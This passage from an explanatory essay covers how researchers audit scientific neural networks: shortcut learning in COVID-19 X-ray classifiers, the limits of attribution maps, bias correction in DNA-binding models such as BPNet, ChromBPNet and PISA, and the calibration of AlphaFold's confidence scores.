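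DeGrave and colleagues used a common type of image network that had first learned to classify ordinary photographs. After further training on Dataset I, it had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset but 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. To the researchers' surprise, training on the supposedly fairer Dataset II didn't help. Networks trained on it scored 0.995 on new images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I.

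The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to shortcuts, had the same problem. The two datasets might also have used different standards for a positive case, because images published in scientific articles probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUROC rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74.

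Even so, the drop alone doesn't prove that the networks had learned shortcuts. A network that looks for real signs of infection could also do worse on images from a different scanner. So the researchers examined what the networks were responding to, using an attribution method called Expected Gradients. The score for pixel i of an X-ray x is the average value of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output and x′ is a random COVID-negative X-ray from the training data. The method calculates the gradient at random points along the straight line between the two images. A pixel gets a high score if changing it from its value in x′ to its value in x would push the output up.

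Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections, and the arrows that authors had drawn on images for their articles. Maps also highlighted the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart, and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. In the map for one positive image, the bottom corners were brightest.

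Because these maps mark only locations, DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of image-generating networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. The training penalised the pair when converting an image and then converting it back failed to recover the original, which encouraged the networks to leave the rest of the image unchanged. The resulting counterfactual images show what an X-ray might have looked like with the opposite diagnosis. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed letters and changed the brightness of the image borders.

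These images show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but a classifier doesn't have to use every difference. When the researchers fed the altered images to their classifiers, the classifiers reliably assigned them to the opposite class, so the generators must have changed much of what the classifiers were using. Because the generators changed lungs and letters together, this test couldn't separate the real signal from the shortcuts.

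In the most convincing experiments, which were simpler, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. With the positive patient's marker, the network's estimate of the negative patient's odds of having COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. The probability for the positive image fell from over 99.9 percent to just under 99 percent, a smaller change in probability but still a large one in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative score as much.

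They also noticed that shoulders tended to reach the top of COVID-positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. When they moved a COVID-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, the network's estimated probability of COVID rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The network still classified the patient as negative, but the position of the shoulders in the image has nothing to do with infection.

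### What testing at another hospital misses

External testing gave the first sign of a problem in both studies. It required no theory of what the networks were doing, but it didn't show what to fix. Inspecting the networks pointed to the markers and shoulders, and the swaps confirmed that the networks were using them. For pneumonia, the altered training sets identified the cause, with little help from heatmaps.

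A more serious limitation is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Suppose more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training data and the external data. A network that recognises men will do better than chance on both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the chest (front to back or back to front) with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher at both familiar and new hospitals. The difference in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets.

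Some of the remaining AUROC of 0.76 could therefore come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure that share. They showed that networks can detect sex, but not that the COVID-19 networks used it. Performance may also have dropped at a new hospital partly because real signs of disease were harder to detect there.

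An earlier case shows that a model can pass external testing despite a dangerous error. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015, and Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* retells it. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could go home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But the team had also trained a model that produced readable rules, and one of them was to send patients with asthma home.

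Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospital had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. The rule therefore described a true pattern in the records. It would have passed a test on new records from the same hospital, and probably from any other hospital with the same policy. It would have failed only when doctors followed it, because they would then have withheld the intensive care that kept these patients' risk low.

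Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned the same rule because they were trained on the same data. They were probably right, but nobody found the rule inside a network. Doctors, rather than the readable model, identified the rule as a mistake, because they knew about asthma and the hospital's policy.

Zech and colleagues worried about a similar case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital but miss patients in the emergency department who don't have a tube yet.

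### Finding errors that nobody suspects

The X-ray researchers interpreted their findings well partly because they knew what to look for. DeGrave and colleagues had read the earlier pneumonia study, so they knew that markers could be a problem. Less familiar signals are easier to miss. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with complete accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, but they worked out why only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

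An attribution map can also look sensible without depending on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and remade the maps. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real connection to learn. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests. Maps based on plain gradients did change. But Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, gave nearly the same maps even after the researchers had randomised the upper layers. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

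This matters for X-rays because a map that highlights the edge of a lung looks just like what a doctor hopes to see. A map that misses the diseased area is also ambiguous. Other researchers had concluded from such misses that attribution maps were unreliable in medical imaging, but DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were right and the networks were ignoring the disease. They found that replacing the highest-scoring 10 percent of pixels in 100 X-rays had a larger effect than replacing random pixels. So their maps did contain information about the network, though not necessarily everything an auditor would need.

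In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation methods would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't know what it was. They planted shortcuts, such as a small text tag or a blurred background, in training images that included medical X-rays, and checked that the resulting networks relied on them. They then tried attribution, methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, and methods that find the training images with the most influence on an output. None was effective when the shortcut was unknown, and they did especially badly on the blur. Attribution also raised false alarms by highlighting artifacts in networks that didn't rely on them.

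The blur is hard to find with a saliency map because it is spread across the image. A map that highlights the letters on an X-ray supports a suspicion that the classifier uses them, but a highlighted background has too many possible explanations to identify blur as the cause.

### What attribution scores cannot determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Expected Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

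Suppose an auditor sees only the scores for one input and has to decide whether a claim about the model's behaviour near that input is true, for example that slightly raising one feature would raise the output. Her *sensitivity* is her chance of accepting the claim in the worst case where it is true. Her *specificity* is her chance of rejecting it in the worst case where it is false. If the models she might face are varied enough, as neural networks easily are, then for any rule she uses to interpret the scores,

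sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

She could reach a total of 1 by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

Three functions of a single input x show why:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = the smaller of 3x and 2 − x
- h(x) = the smaller of 2x and 1

The functions f, g and h are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the baseline is 0, every complete method must give x a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for all three. But if we raise x from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1, g falls to 0.9, and h stays at 1. An auditor who sees only the score of 1 can't tell these models apart. If she says "the output will rise" with probability p, she is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. With several inputs, the proof also needs linearity.

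DeGrave and colleagues preferred Expected Gradients partly because it is mathematically guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The theorem is compatible with this guarantee because the two involve different senses of "important". In the function h, the input x is important relative to the baseline because changing it from 0 to 1 changes the output, but it is unimportant when the question is what a small change at x = 1 would do.

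The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that completeness and linearity can't by themselves justify trusting an attribution map, but not that any actual X-ray network behaves like g or that such maps are usually misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. In the example, trying x = 1.1 answers the question. Swapping the side markers did the same for the X-rays, and would have worked without a map if somebody had thought of it.

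### Newer ways to look for shortcuts

Several researchers have tried to make the search for shortcuts depend less on a good guess. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes a network that edits images before they reach the classifier. It learns to paint over the parts of an image that would reveal a shortcut, and people can inspect what it painted over. The developers used it on several datasets, including COVID-19 X-rays. The method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but the shortcut has to be confined to part of the image. The network could remove a letter in the corner, but it isn't designed for a difference that affects the whole picture.

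Differences of that kind occur in practice. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* introduced "detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled. They found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Attribution maps handle this sort of shortcut worst, so the detectives are an improvement. However, each detective finds only the property it was trained to find, so finding no sharpness or contrast shortcuts doesn't rule out others.

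Detectives also examine the data rather than the diagnostic network, and a network might not use a shortcut that its data contain. Something similar happened in research on language. Models could often predict whether one sentence followed from another after reading only one of the two, but a 2022 study found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on that shortcut. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use this case to argue that behavioural tests often can't settle what a model is doing, and that interpretability could if its claims met scientific standards.

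Lee and colleagues set three standards for claims about a network. A claim should be *falsifiable*, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, which for them includes holding up on data unlike the data that suggested it. And it should be *predictive*, meaning people can use it to anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. They don't discuss the impossibility theorem or the experiments with planted shortcuts, but their standards suggest a way to use attribution maps despite both. Researchers can draw hypotheses from the maps and then test them by experiment.

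The claim about side markers does well by these standards. It was falsifiable, because the swap might have had no more effect than a random patch. It also predicts that the network will fail at hospitals that use different markers. On reproducibility, DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that they had audited hundreds of versions of their model, and that changing the network's design made little difference but collecting better data made a large one. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

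That advice also addresses a problem that no explanation method can solve alone. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a translation model that was trained only on examples of male doctors. A neuron that is active for every doctor is also active for every man in the data, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the evidence equally well. Similarly, a pattern inside an X-ray network that responds to every image from the COVID-19 collection could represent the disease or the collection. To tell which, researchers need images that have one without the other, such as X-rays of COVID-19 patients taken at the hospital that supplied the negative images.

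Sparse autoencoders try to list a network's learned features, so researchers can look for unexpected signals without first guessing what they are. The results that Lee and colleagues review are mixed and come mostly from language models. Sparse autoencoders have helped to find mislabelled data and simple misleading signals there, but they often fail on unfamiliar data, and a feature identified in one kind of text may not work the same way in another. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards. None meets all three, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

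Concept bottleneck models give explanations that are easier to falsify. Such a model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as the visible signs of arthritis in a knee, and then bases its diagnosis on them. An expert can see at once if the model predicts a bone spur that isn't there. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study of knee X-rays in which the model's performance improved significantly when experts could correct the concepts it predicted. But the part of the model that predicts bone spurs is still a neural network, and it could learn to predict them from the letter in the corner of the image.

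## DNA models: separating laboratory bias from biology

The side markers on the X-rays came from how hospitals take and collect images. In genetics, a misleading signal can come from the chemistry of the experiment. Many laboratory methods use enzymes to cut DNA, and an enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. A network trained on the results learns the enzyme's bias along with the biology. But geneticists have an advantage over radiologists, because they can test a prediction by changing the DNA of a living cell.

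### From a sequence to a signal

DNA is a chain built from four bases, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to stretches of DNA that control when a cell uses its genes. Each transcription factor binds to a short pattern of bases, called a motif, but only to a small fraction of the motif's copies in the genome. Biologists want to know how the bound copies differ from the rest.

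*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network called BPNet. The researchers measured where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used an enzyme that digests DNA from one end until it reaches the bound protein, then counted how many pieces ended at each base.

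BPNet learns to predict these counts from the sequence:

1. The researchers turn a stretch of 1,000 bases into numbers, writing A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on.
2. The first layer slides 64 filters along the sequence. Each filter covers 25 bases and gives a high number where they match the pattern in its weights.
3. Nine more layers combine these numbers over longer and longer distances, so the prediction at one base can depend on any other base in the stretch.
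4. For each protein, the network outputs the total count for the stretch and the share of that total at each base, called the profile.

On chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet located the peaks in the profile about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total signal in a region. Its predicted totals correlated with the measurements at 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats. Avsec and colleagues suspect that the total also depends on more distant DNA or on how the cell has packed the region.

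To see which bases a prediction rests on, they used an attribution method called DeepLIFT. It compares the output f(x) for a sequence with the output f(r) for a blank reference and divides the difference among the n bases:

f(x) − f(r) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Another program then grouped similar high-scoring stretches into 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, mobile pieces of DNA that have left near-identical copies across the genome. The scores highlighted the short parts of these repeats that predicted binding, whereas a search for common sequences would find the whole repeat.

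### Moving motifs around inside the model

The scores describe a sequence as it is, so they don't show what would happen if a motif were somewhere else. Avsec and colleagues tested this on the trained network. They put a Nanog motif into random sequences and recorded the average height, h₁, of the predicted Nanog peak. Then they added a Sox2 motif at a chosen distance and recorded the new height, h₂. If the peak rises from 20 to 30, for example, the ratio h₂/h₁ is 1.5, and the second motif has increased predicted binding by half. They repeated this for many distances and for other pairs of motifs. They also replaced motifs in natural sequences with random bases and found smaller effects with a very similar pattern.

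According to the model, a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind, but a Nanog motif doesn't help Sox2 bind. The effect is strongest when the motifs are within about 35 bases of each other, and it rises and falls about every 10.5 bases, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. This suggests that Nanog binds best when the two motifs are on the same side of the helix. Nobody had given the network information about the helix. The measured Nanog counts show the same pattern, so it isn't an artifact of the network, but the network was trained on those counts.

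As an independent check, the researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in either a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif in one region of the stem cells' DNA. They grew three separate cell lines with each change. As BPNet had predicted, breaking the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding there and reduced Nanog binding across the region, while breaking the Nanog motif weakened Nanog binding around it but did not affect Sox2 binding.

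The experiment confirms the one-way relationship at one place in the genome. It is weaker evidence for the 10.5-base rule, because nobody moved a motif half a turn around the helix in a cell to see whether Nanog binding fell. The cause of the rhythm is also unknown. Nanog may touch the neighbouring protein, or it may prefer the exposed side of DNA wrapped around other proteins. The motifs themselves have wider support. *JASPAR 2026* adds motifs from BPNet models for 240 human transcription factors to a reference database, after curators checked the motifs against test-tube evidence.

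### The enzyme's signature

Most DNA in a cell is wound around proteins called histones. A nucleosome is one spool of histones with the roughly 150 bases of DNA wound around it. Control regions that are in use often have no nucleosomes, so enzymes can reach them. ATAC-seq, a common way to find these open regions, counts the cuts that an enzyme called Tn5 makes at each position in the DNA. An older method, DNase-seq, uses the enzyme DNase-I instead.

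In the preprint *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) adapted BPNet to predict such data. They first trained it on ATAC-seq results from human cells without correcting for the enzyme, and it predicted those results well. They then computed attribution scores separately for its two outputs. The bases that mattered for the total matched the motifs of well-known transcription factors. Many of those that mattered for the profile matched no transcription factor motif but closely resembled the sequences Tn5 prefers to cut.

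Ordinary testing would have missed this, because Tn5 has the same preferences on every chromosome and learning them improves the network's score. The problem appears only when someone interprets the network to learn about biology. This is a better case for looking inside than the X-ray example, where a drop in performance at other hospitals gave the first sign of trouble. But biologists already knew that Tn5 was biased and had written programs to correct for it, so Pampari and colleagues recognised its signature.

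Their correction treats the chance of a cut at each base as the product of a part due to the enzyme and a part due to the biology. In logarithms, the parts add up, apart from a constant that makes the shares total 1:

ln P(measured) = ln P(enzyme) + ln P(biology)

Suppose Tn5 cuts two sites equally often in a cell but would cut the first twice as often if both were equally open. Then the second site must be twice as open as the first.

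Pampari and colleagues trained a small network to learn the enzyme's bias from closed regions, where transcription factors have little effect. They checked whether it had also learned transcription factor motifs and, if so, retrained it on regions with even fewer cuts. They then froze this bias model and combined its output with that of a larger network during training, so the larger network had to learn only what the bias model couldn't explain. Removing the bias model after training leaves the corrected prediction. Measuring the enzyme's preferences on bare DNA instead removed only part of the bias, apparently because Tn5 behaves differently on DNA packed in a cell.

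One check of whether the correction removes the enzyme's bias and leaves the biology used GATA1, a protein that one of the cell types doesn't make. Its motif should leave no trace in those cells. Only the uncorrected model predicted one.

Another check resembles Hacking's two microscopes, because ATAC-seq and DNase-seq use enzymes (Tn5 and DNase-I, respectively) with different sequence preferences. Pampari and colleagues compared profiles from the two methods at 30,000 places, using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles. The average distance was 0.81 for the raw measurements, which are noisy, 0.58 for the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 for the corrected ones. Erasing real signals could also make the profiles more alike, but the corrected models still showed deep traces for some transcription factors and shallow ones for others, and the two methods agreed closely on which factors left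 deep traces.

Pampari and colleagues also tested a prediction in mouse embryos. A patient with a severe, undiagnosed disorder of brain development had a single changed base in a stretch of DNA that is open in developing neurons. The model predicted that the change would make the stretch 40 percent less accessible by creating a binding site for NR2F1, a protein that represses genes. The researchers put both versions of the stretch into embryos, each attached to a gene that makes its activity visible. The patient's version was inactive in the forebrain and hindbrain and weaker in the midbrain, while a nearby change that the model had predicted to be harmless made no difference. The result supports the prediction that this base matters, but it doesn't show that NR2F1 is the protein involved or that the change caused the patient's illness. Because related transcription factors have very similar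 motifs, *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025), which used ChromBPNet on blood cells, treats its motif assignments as still needing experimental validation.

### One score for every pair of bases

BPNet and ChromBPNet give each input base a single score for the whole profile, which can hide a real effect. If a motif lowers the signal by 2 at its centre and raises it by 1 on either side, its score is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the motif seems to have no effect.

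*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). PISA separately scores the effect of each input base on the predicted signal at each output base, and displays the scores as a grid. In a model of fruit fly embryos, the grid showed that repeats of the bases CA make a small dip in accessibility with raised edges. The ordinary score for the total count had shown nothing there. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats with random bases in the model's input, the dip flattened but the total hardly changed.

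The grid also shows enzyme bias. An enzyme responds to the bases right next to its cut, so its bias appears as a narrow band along the diagonal, where i and j are nearly equal. A motif that opens up the surrounding DNA appears as a long stripe, because it affects the output over hundreds of bases.

This was useful for MNase-seq, the standard way to map nucleosomes. An enzyme called MNase digests exposed DNA, and researchers sequence the pieces that the nucleosomes protected. MNase cuts more readily near A and T. *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data* (Chung, Dunkel and colleagues, 2010) had shown that this bias strongly distorts both the maps and the models that predict nucleosomes from sequence. PISA revealed the bias in a network trained on yeast. McAnany said in a 2026 announcement from the Stowers Institute, where he works, "The model got the answer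 right, but not only for the reason we expected." The bias was already known, but PISA provided a new way to separate it from the biology.

ChromBPNet's method needs regions where the data reflect almost nothing but the enzyme's preferences, and such regions are hard to find when nucleosomes cover most of the genome. McAnany and colleagues instead trained their network to predict the left and right ends of the protected pieces separately. A base that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, whereas one that only attracts the enzyme should affect just the nearby end. If a base next to the left end scores 0.9 for that end and 0.2 for the matching right end, 0.2 is its effect on the nucleosome and the remaining 0.7 is bias. The researchers added up the bias scores for each output base to get a profile of the enzyme's preferences, then used it to train a bias model like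 ChromBPNet's.

The subtraction works because PISA's scores are approximately complete and linear. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to such scores, but the scores can still divide an output into parts, and the subtraction requires only that.

Two older corrections left more of the bias behind. But the researchers measured the remaining bias with PISA's own scores, so this comparison doesn't show that everything left in the corrected model is biology. The main motifs in that model are more reassuring, because biologists already knew that they affect nucleosomes. These include the motifs of two yeast proteins, Reb1 and Abf1, and runs of the base A.

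### From nucleosomes to chromatin domains

The corrected model also contained something unexpected. A Reb1 or Abf1 motif influences a row of four or five nucleosomes, usually on both sides but sometimes mostly on one. McAnany and colleagues suspected that something in the sequence was blocking the effect on the other side, so they inserted a motif at every position in the yeast genome, in the model, and computed

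L = (total change to the left) − (total change to the right)

Near the gene *RER2*, an Abf1 motif at one position mostly changed the nucleosomes to its left. Sixty bases further along, it had little effect, and another sixty bases along, it mostly changed the nucleosomes to its right. A barrier is the point where L changes from positive to negative. The researchers searched for barriers using each of four motifs with each of two ways of detecting the sign change, and kept the 4,498 barriers that appeared in at least seven of the eight searches.

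They then compared these with published maps from Micro-C, an experiment that records which pieces of DNA lie close together inside the cell. The maps divide the genome into chromatin domains, stretches whose DNA mostly touches other DNA in the same stretch. More than half of the barriers were within 100 bases of a published domain boundary.

The network was not trained on the Micro-C data, so this overlap is evidence from outside it, but it is only a correlation. Barriers and boundaries both occur mainly at promoters, where cells start reading genes, so they could coincide for separate reasons. Micro-C also cuts DNA with MNase, which makes the two methods less independent than Hacking's microscopes. Julia Zeitlinger, who led the study, says in the Stowers Institute announcement that "we have the exact sequences driving it", but the overlap does not establish that. Most barriers are not near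 both a mapped transcription factor motif and a measured binding site. Many consist of several runs of A, which no known yeast transcription factor binds, and nobody knows how these would hold a boundary in place.

McAnany and colleagues also claim that their barriers locate the boundaries more precisely than Micro-C does, because Abf1 motifs cluster more tightly around the barriers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the barriers come from a model that positions nucleosomes largely by such motifs. The barriers might therefore lie close to the motifs even if the true boundaries don't.

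The researchers tested the model's predictions about nucleosomes in living yeast. At the promoter of the gene *PHO5*, a nucleosome normally covers a binding site for the transcription factor Pho4. A search program looked for up to three mutations that would uncover the site, and its design created a new Abf1 motif nearby. When the researchers made these mutations in yeast, the nucleosome moved to the right, as predicted. They also tested two other designs. One worked, but for the other the model wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. The announcement says only that the predictions worked. Two successes out of three are good evidence that the model has learned something about what positions nucleosomes, but the experiments didn't test the claim about domains. To test that, somebody would have to remove a predicted barrier from living yeast and use Micro-C to see whether the boundary disappears.

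## AlphaFold: what a confidence score covers

The yeast researchers could test all three of their designs, but biologists have millions of predicted protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape often determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Boge writes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that scientists know roughly 300,000 structures from experiments, while AI has predicted more than 200 million.

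Nobody will check most of these predictions, so people need another way to tell which ones are accurate. AlphaFold supplies confidence scores for this purpose. The second benefit claimed for interpretability is knowing when to trust an output, and if the scores already make that possible, there is less reason to look inside the network.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

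ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their average stated confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 (460) | 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 (210) | 0.05 |
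| Below 0.7 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 (120) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04. The stated confidence is off by 4 percentage points on average, too high in the upper two bins and too low in the bottom one.

Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a serious failure. Suppose 30 of the 500 predictions in the top bin concern an unusual kind of case, and only 10 of those 30 are right. The ECE is still 0.04, but someone who works only on the unusual cases sees a confidence of about 95 percent when the success rate is 33 percent.

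### AlphaFold's two scores

AlphaFold2 (2020) gives each residue, or amino acid in a protein chain, a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The LDDT compares a predicted structure with a known one. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that it takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the known structure and counts how many of their distances the prediction preserves. It does this for several tolerances, typically 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å), and averages the results. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

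For example, suppose a residue has four such distances, and the predicted values are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. One error is under 0.5 Å, two are under 1 Å, and three are under both 2 Å and 4 Å. The LDDT is the average of 25, 50, 75 and 75 percent, or about 56.

This is a local measure, because LDDT doesn't line up the two structures as wholes. If a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold gets both halves right but the angle between them wrong, nearly all the short distances are still right and nearly every residue should get a high score. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore recommends using pLDDT to judge a single domain, meaning one compact part of a protein, but not how several domains fit together.

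AlphaFold's other score, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the hinge. For two residues i and j, it estimates how far residue j would be from its true position, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were aligned at residue i. If the prediction of the hinge is uncertain, the PAE should be small for two residues in the same half and large for two in different halves.

AlphaFold2 learned to produce these scores from proteins whose structures scientists had already determined by experiment. During training, a program can therefore calculate the real LDDT of each residue and the real displacement for each pair. Extra output layers learn to predict these values from the network's internal activity. For pLDDT, they use 384 numbers that represent each residue. When a biologist submits a protein whose structure is unknown, the same layers estimate the values.

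pLDDT is therefore well calibrated if residues with a score of 90 have a real LDDT of about 90 on average. A score of 90 doesn't mean that a residue has a 90 percent chance of being in the right place. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared pLDDT with real LDDT on 10,215 recently published protein chains kept out of training, and describes the score as well calibrated.

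### High scores compared with experiments

To determine a structure by crystallography, scientists pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and build a model of the atoms that fits the map. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold2's predictions with the maps as well as with the deposited models, because those models can contain mistakes too.

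They calculated maps of 102 proteins without any information from the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions.

The researchers also laid each prediction over the deposited model and measured how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its proper place:

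| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Some disagreement is normal because proteins are flexible and a crystal can squeeze them. When the researchers compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5 percent of residues differed by more than 2 Å. The most confident predictions differ from experimental structures by about twice as much.

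The score is informative because errors grow steadily as it falls. A rate of one large error in ten doesn't show that the top scores are overconfident, because the errors were measured by superimposing whole structures. They therefore include residues in correctly predicted domains that are in the wrong position, which pLDDT ignores by design. Terwilliger and colleagues found their results generally consistent with DeepMind's estimates of AlphaFold's errors. A user can trust the calibration, but a score above 90 doesn't guarantee that a residue is in the right position.

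The details matter most to people who design drugs, because a drug molecule touches the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 percent of the side chains were arranged differently from those in the deposited model, and 7 percent clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6 and 2 percent. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that matter most to biologists, since 7 percent of the 733 residues that papers about these proteins mentioned by name contradicted the map.

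### Mutations and alternative shapes

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein chain without the small molecules, metal ions and chemical modifications that often accompany it in a cell. Its scores estimate agreement with a structure in the archive, so they don't estimate how the protein would change if somebody added a drug or altered a residue. AlphaFold3 and similar programs accept small molecules as input, and researchers have tested how well they predict such changes.

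Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, tested AlphaFold3 on 6,967 proteins in which a single amino acid differed from the normal version. Two experiments on the same protein never give exactly the same structure, so they measured the effect of a mutation as a ratio:

(average difference between mutant and normal structures) / (average difference between repeated normal structures)

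A ratio of 1 means the mutation changed the shape no more than repeating the experiment did, which was true of many mutations. At the site of the mutation, the logarithms of the predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of about 0.55. When Liu and colleagues looked only at mutations with large effects, the correlation fell to about 0.2.

A correlation often falls when researchers keep only part of the data's range, so the drop might have been a statistical side effect. But the researchers also calculated how much each mutation changed the protein's exposure to water. The change in exposure had a correlation of about 0.6 with the measured changes in shape, and that correlation did not fall for large changes in shape. AlphaFold3 therefore seems to have real difficulty with the mutations that matter most. The water measure can't replace AlphaFold3, because calculating it requires the mutant's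 structure.

Many proteins also switch between shapes. AlphaFold3 and its relatives start with the atoms in random positions and move them into a structure in many small steps, so repeated runs can give different shapes. If such a model had learned the physics, it would produce each shape as often as the real protein adopts it. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) tested this on Boltz-2, a newer model of the same type. A rare shape might appear once in a million runs, so Hasyim used a method that steers the model towards rare shapes and then corrects for the steering.

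One of his test cases was chignolin, an artificial protein of only ten residues. In experiments it is unfolded about 45 percent of the time, but in Boltz-2 it leaves the folded shape only 0.0025 percent of the time. For Src, an enzyme with an active and an inactive shape, the model produced only the inactive one. Yet the parts of Src that moved most in the model were largely those that differ between the two shapes. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics but strongly favours shapes like the crystal structures in its training data. The movements in Src are weaker evidence of physics than they look, because the model could have learned from other structures of similar enzymes which parts vary.

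### Binding sites where the ligand no longer fits

A ligand is a small molecule that attaches to a protein, and most drugs are ligands. Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. They do well on standard tests, but a model could pass these by recalling similar complexes from its training data. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made changes that should have displaced the ligand.

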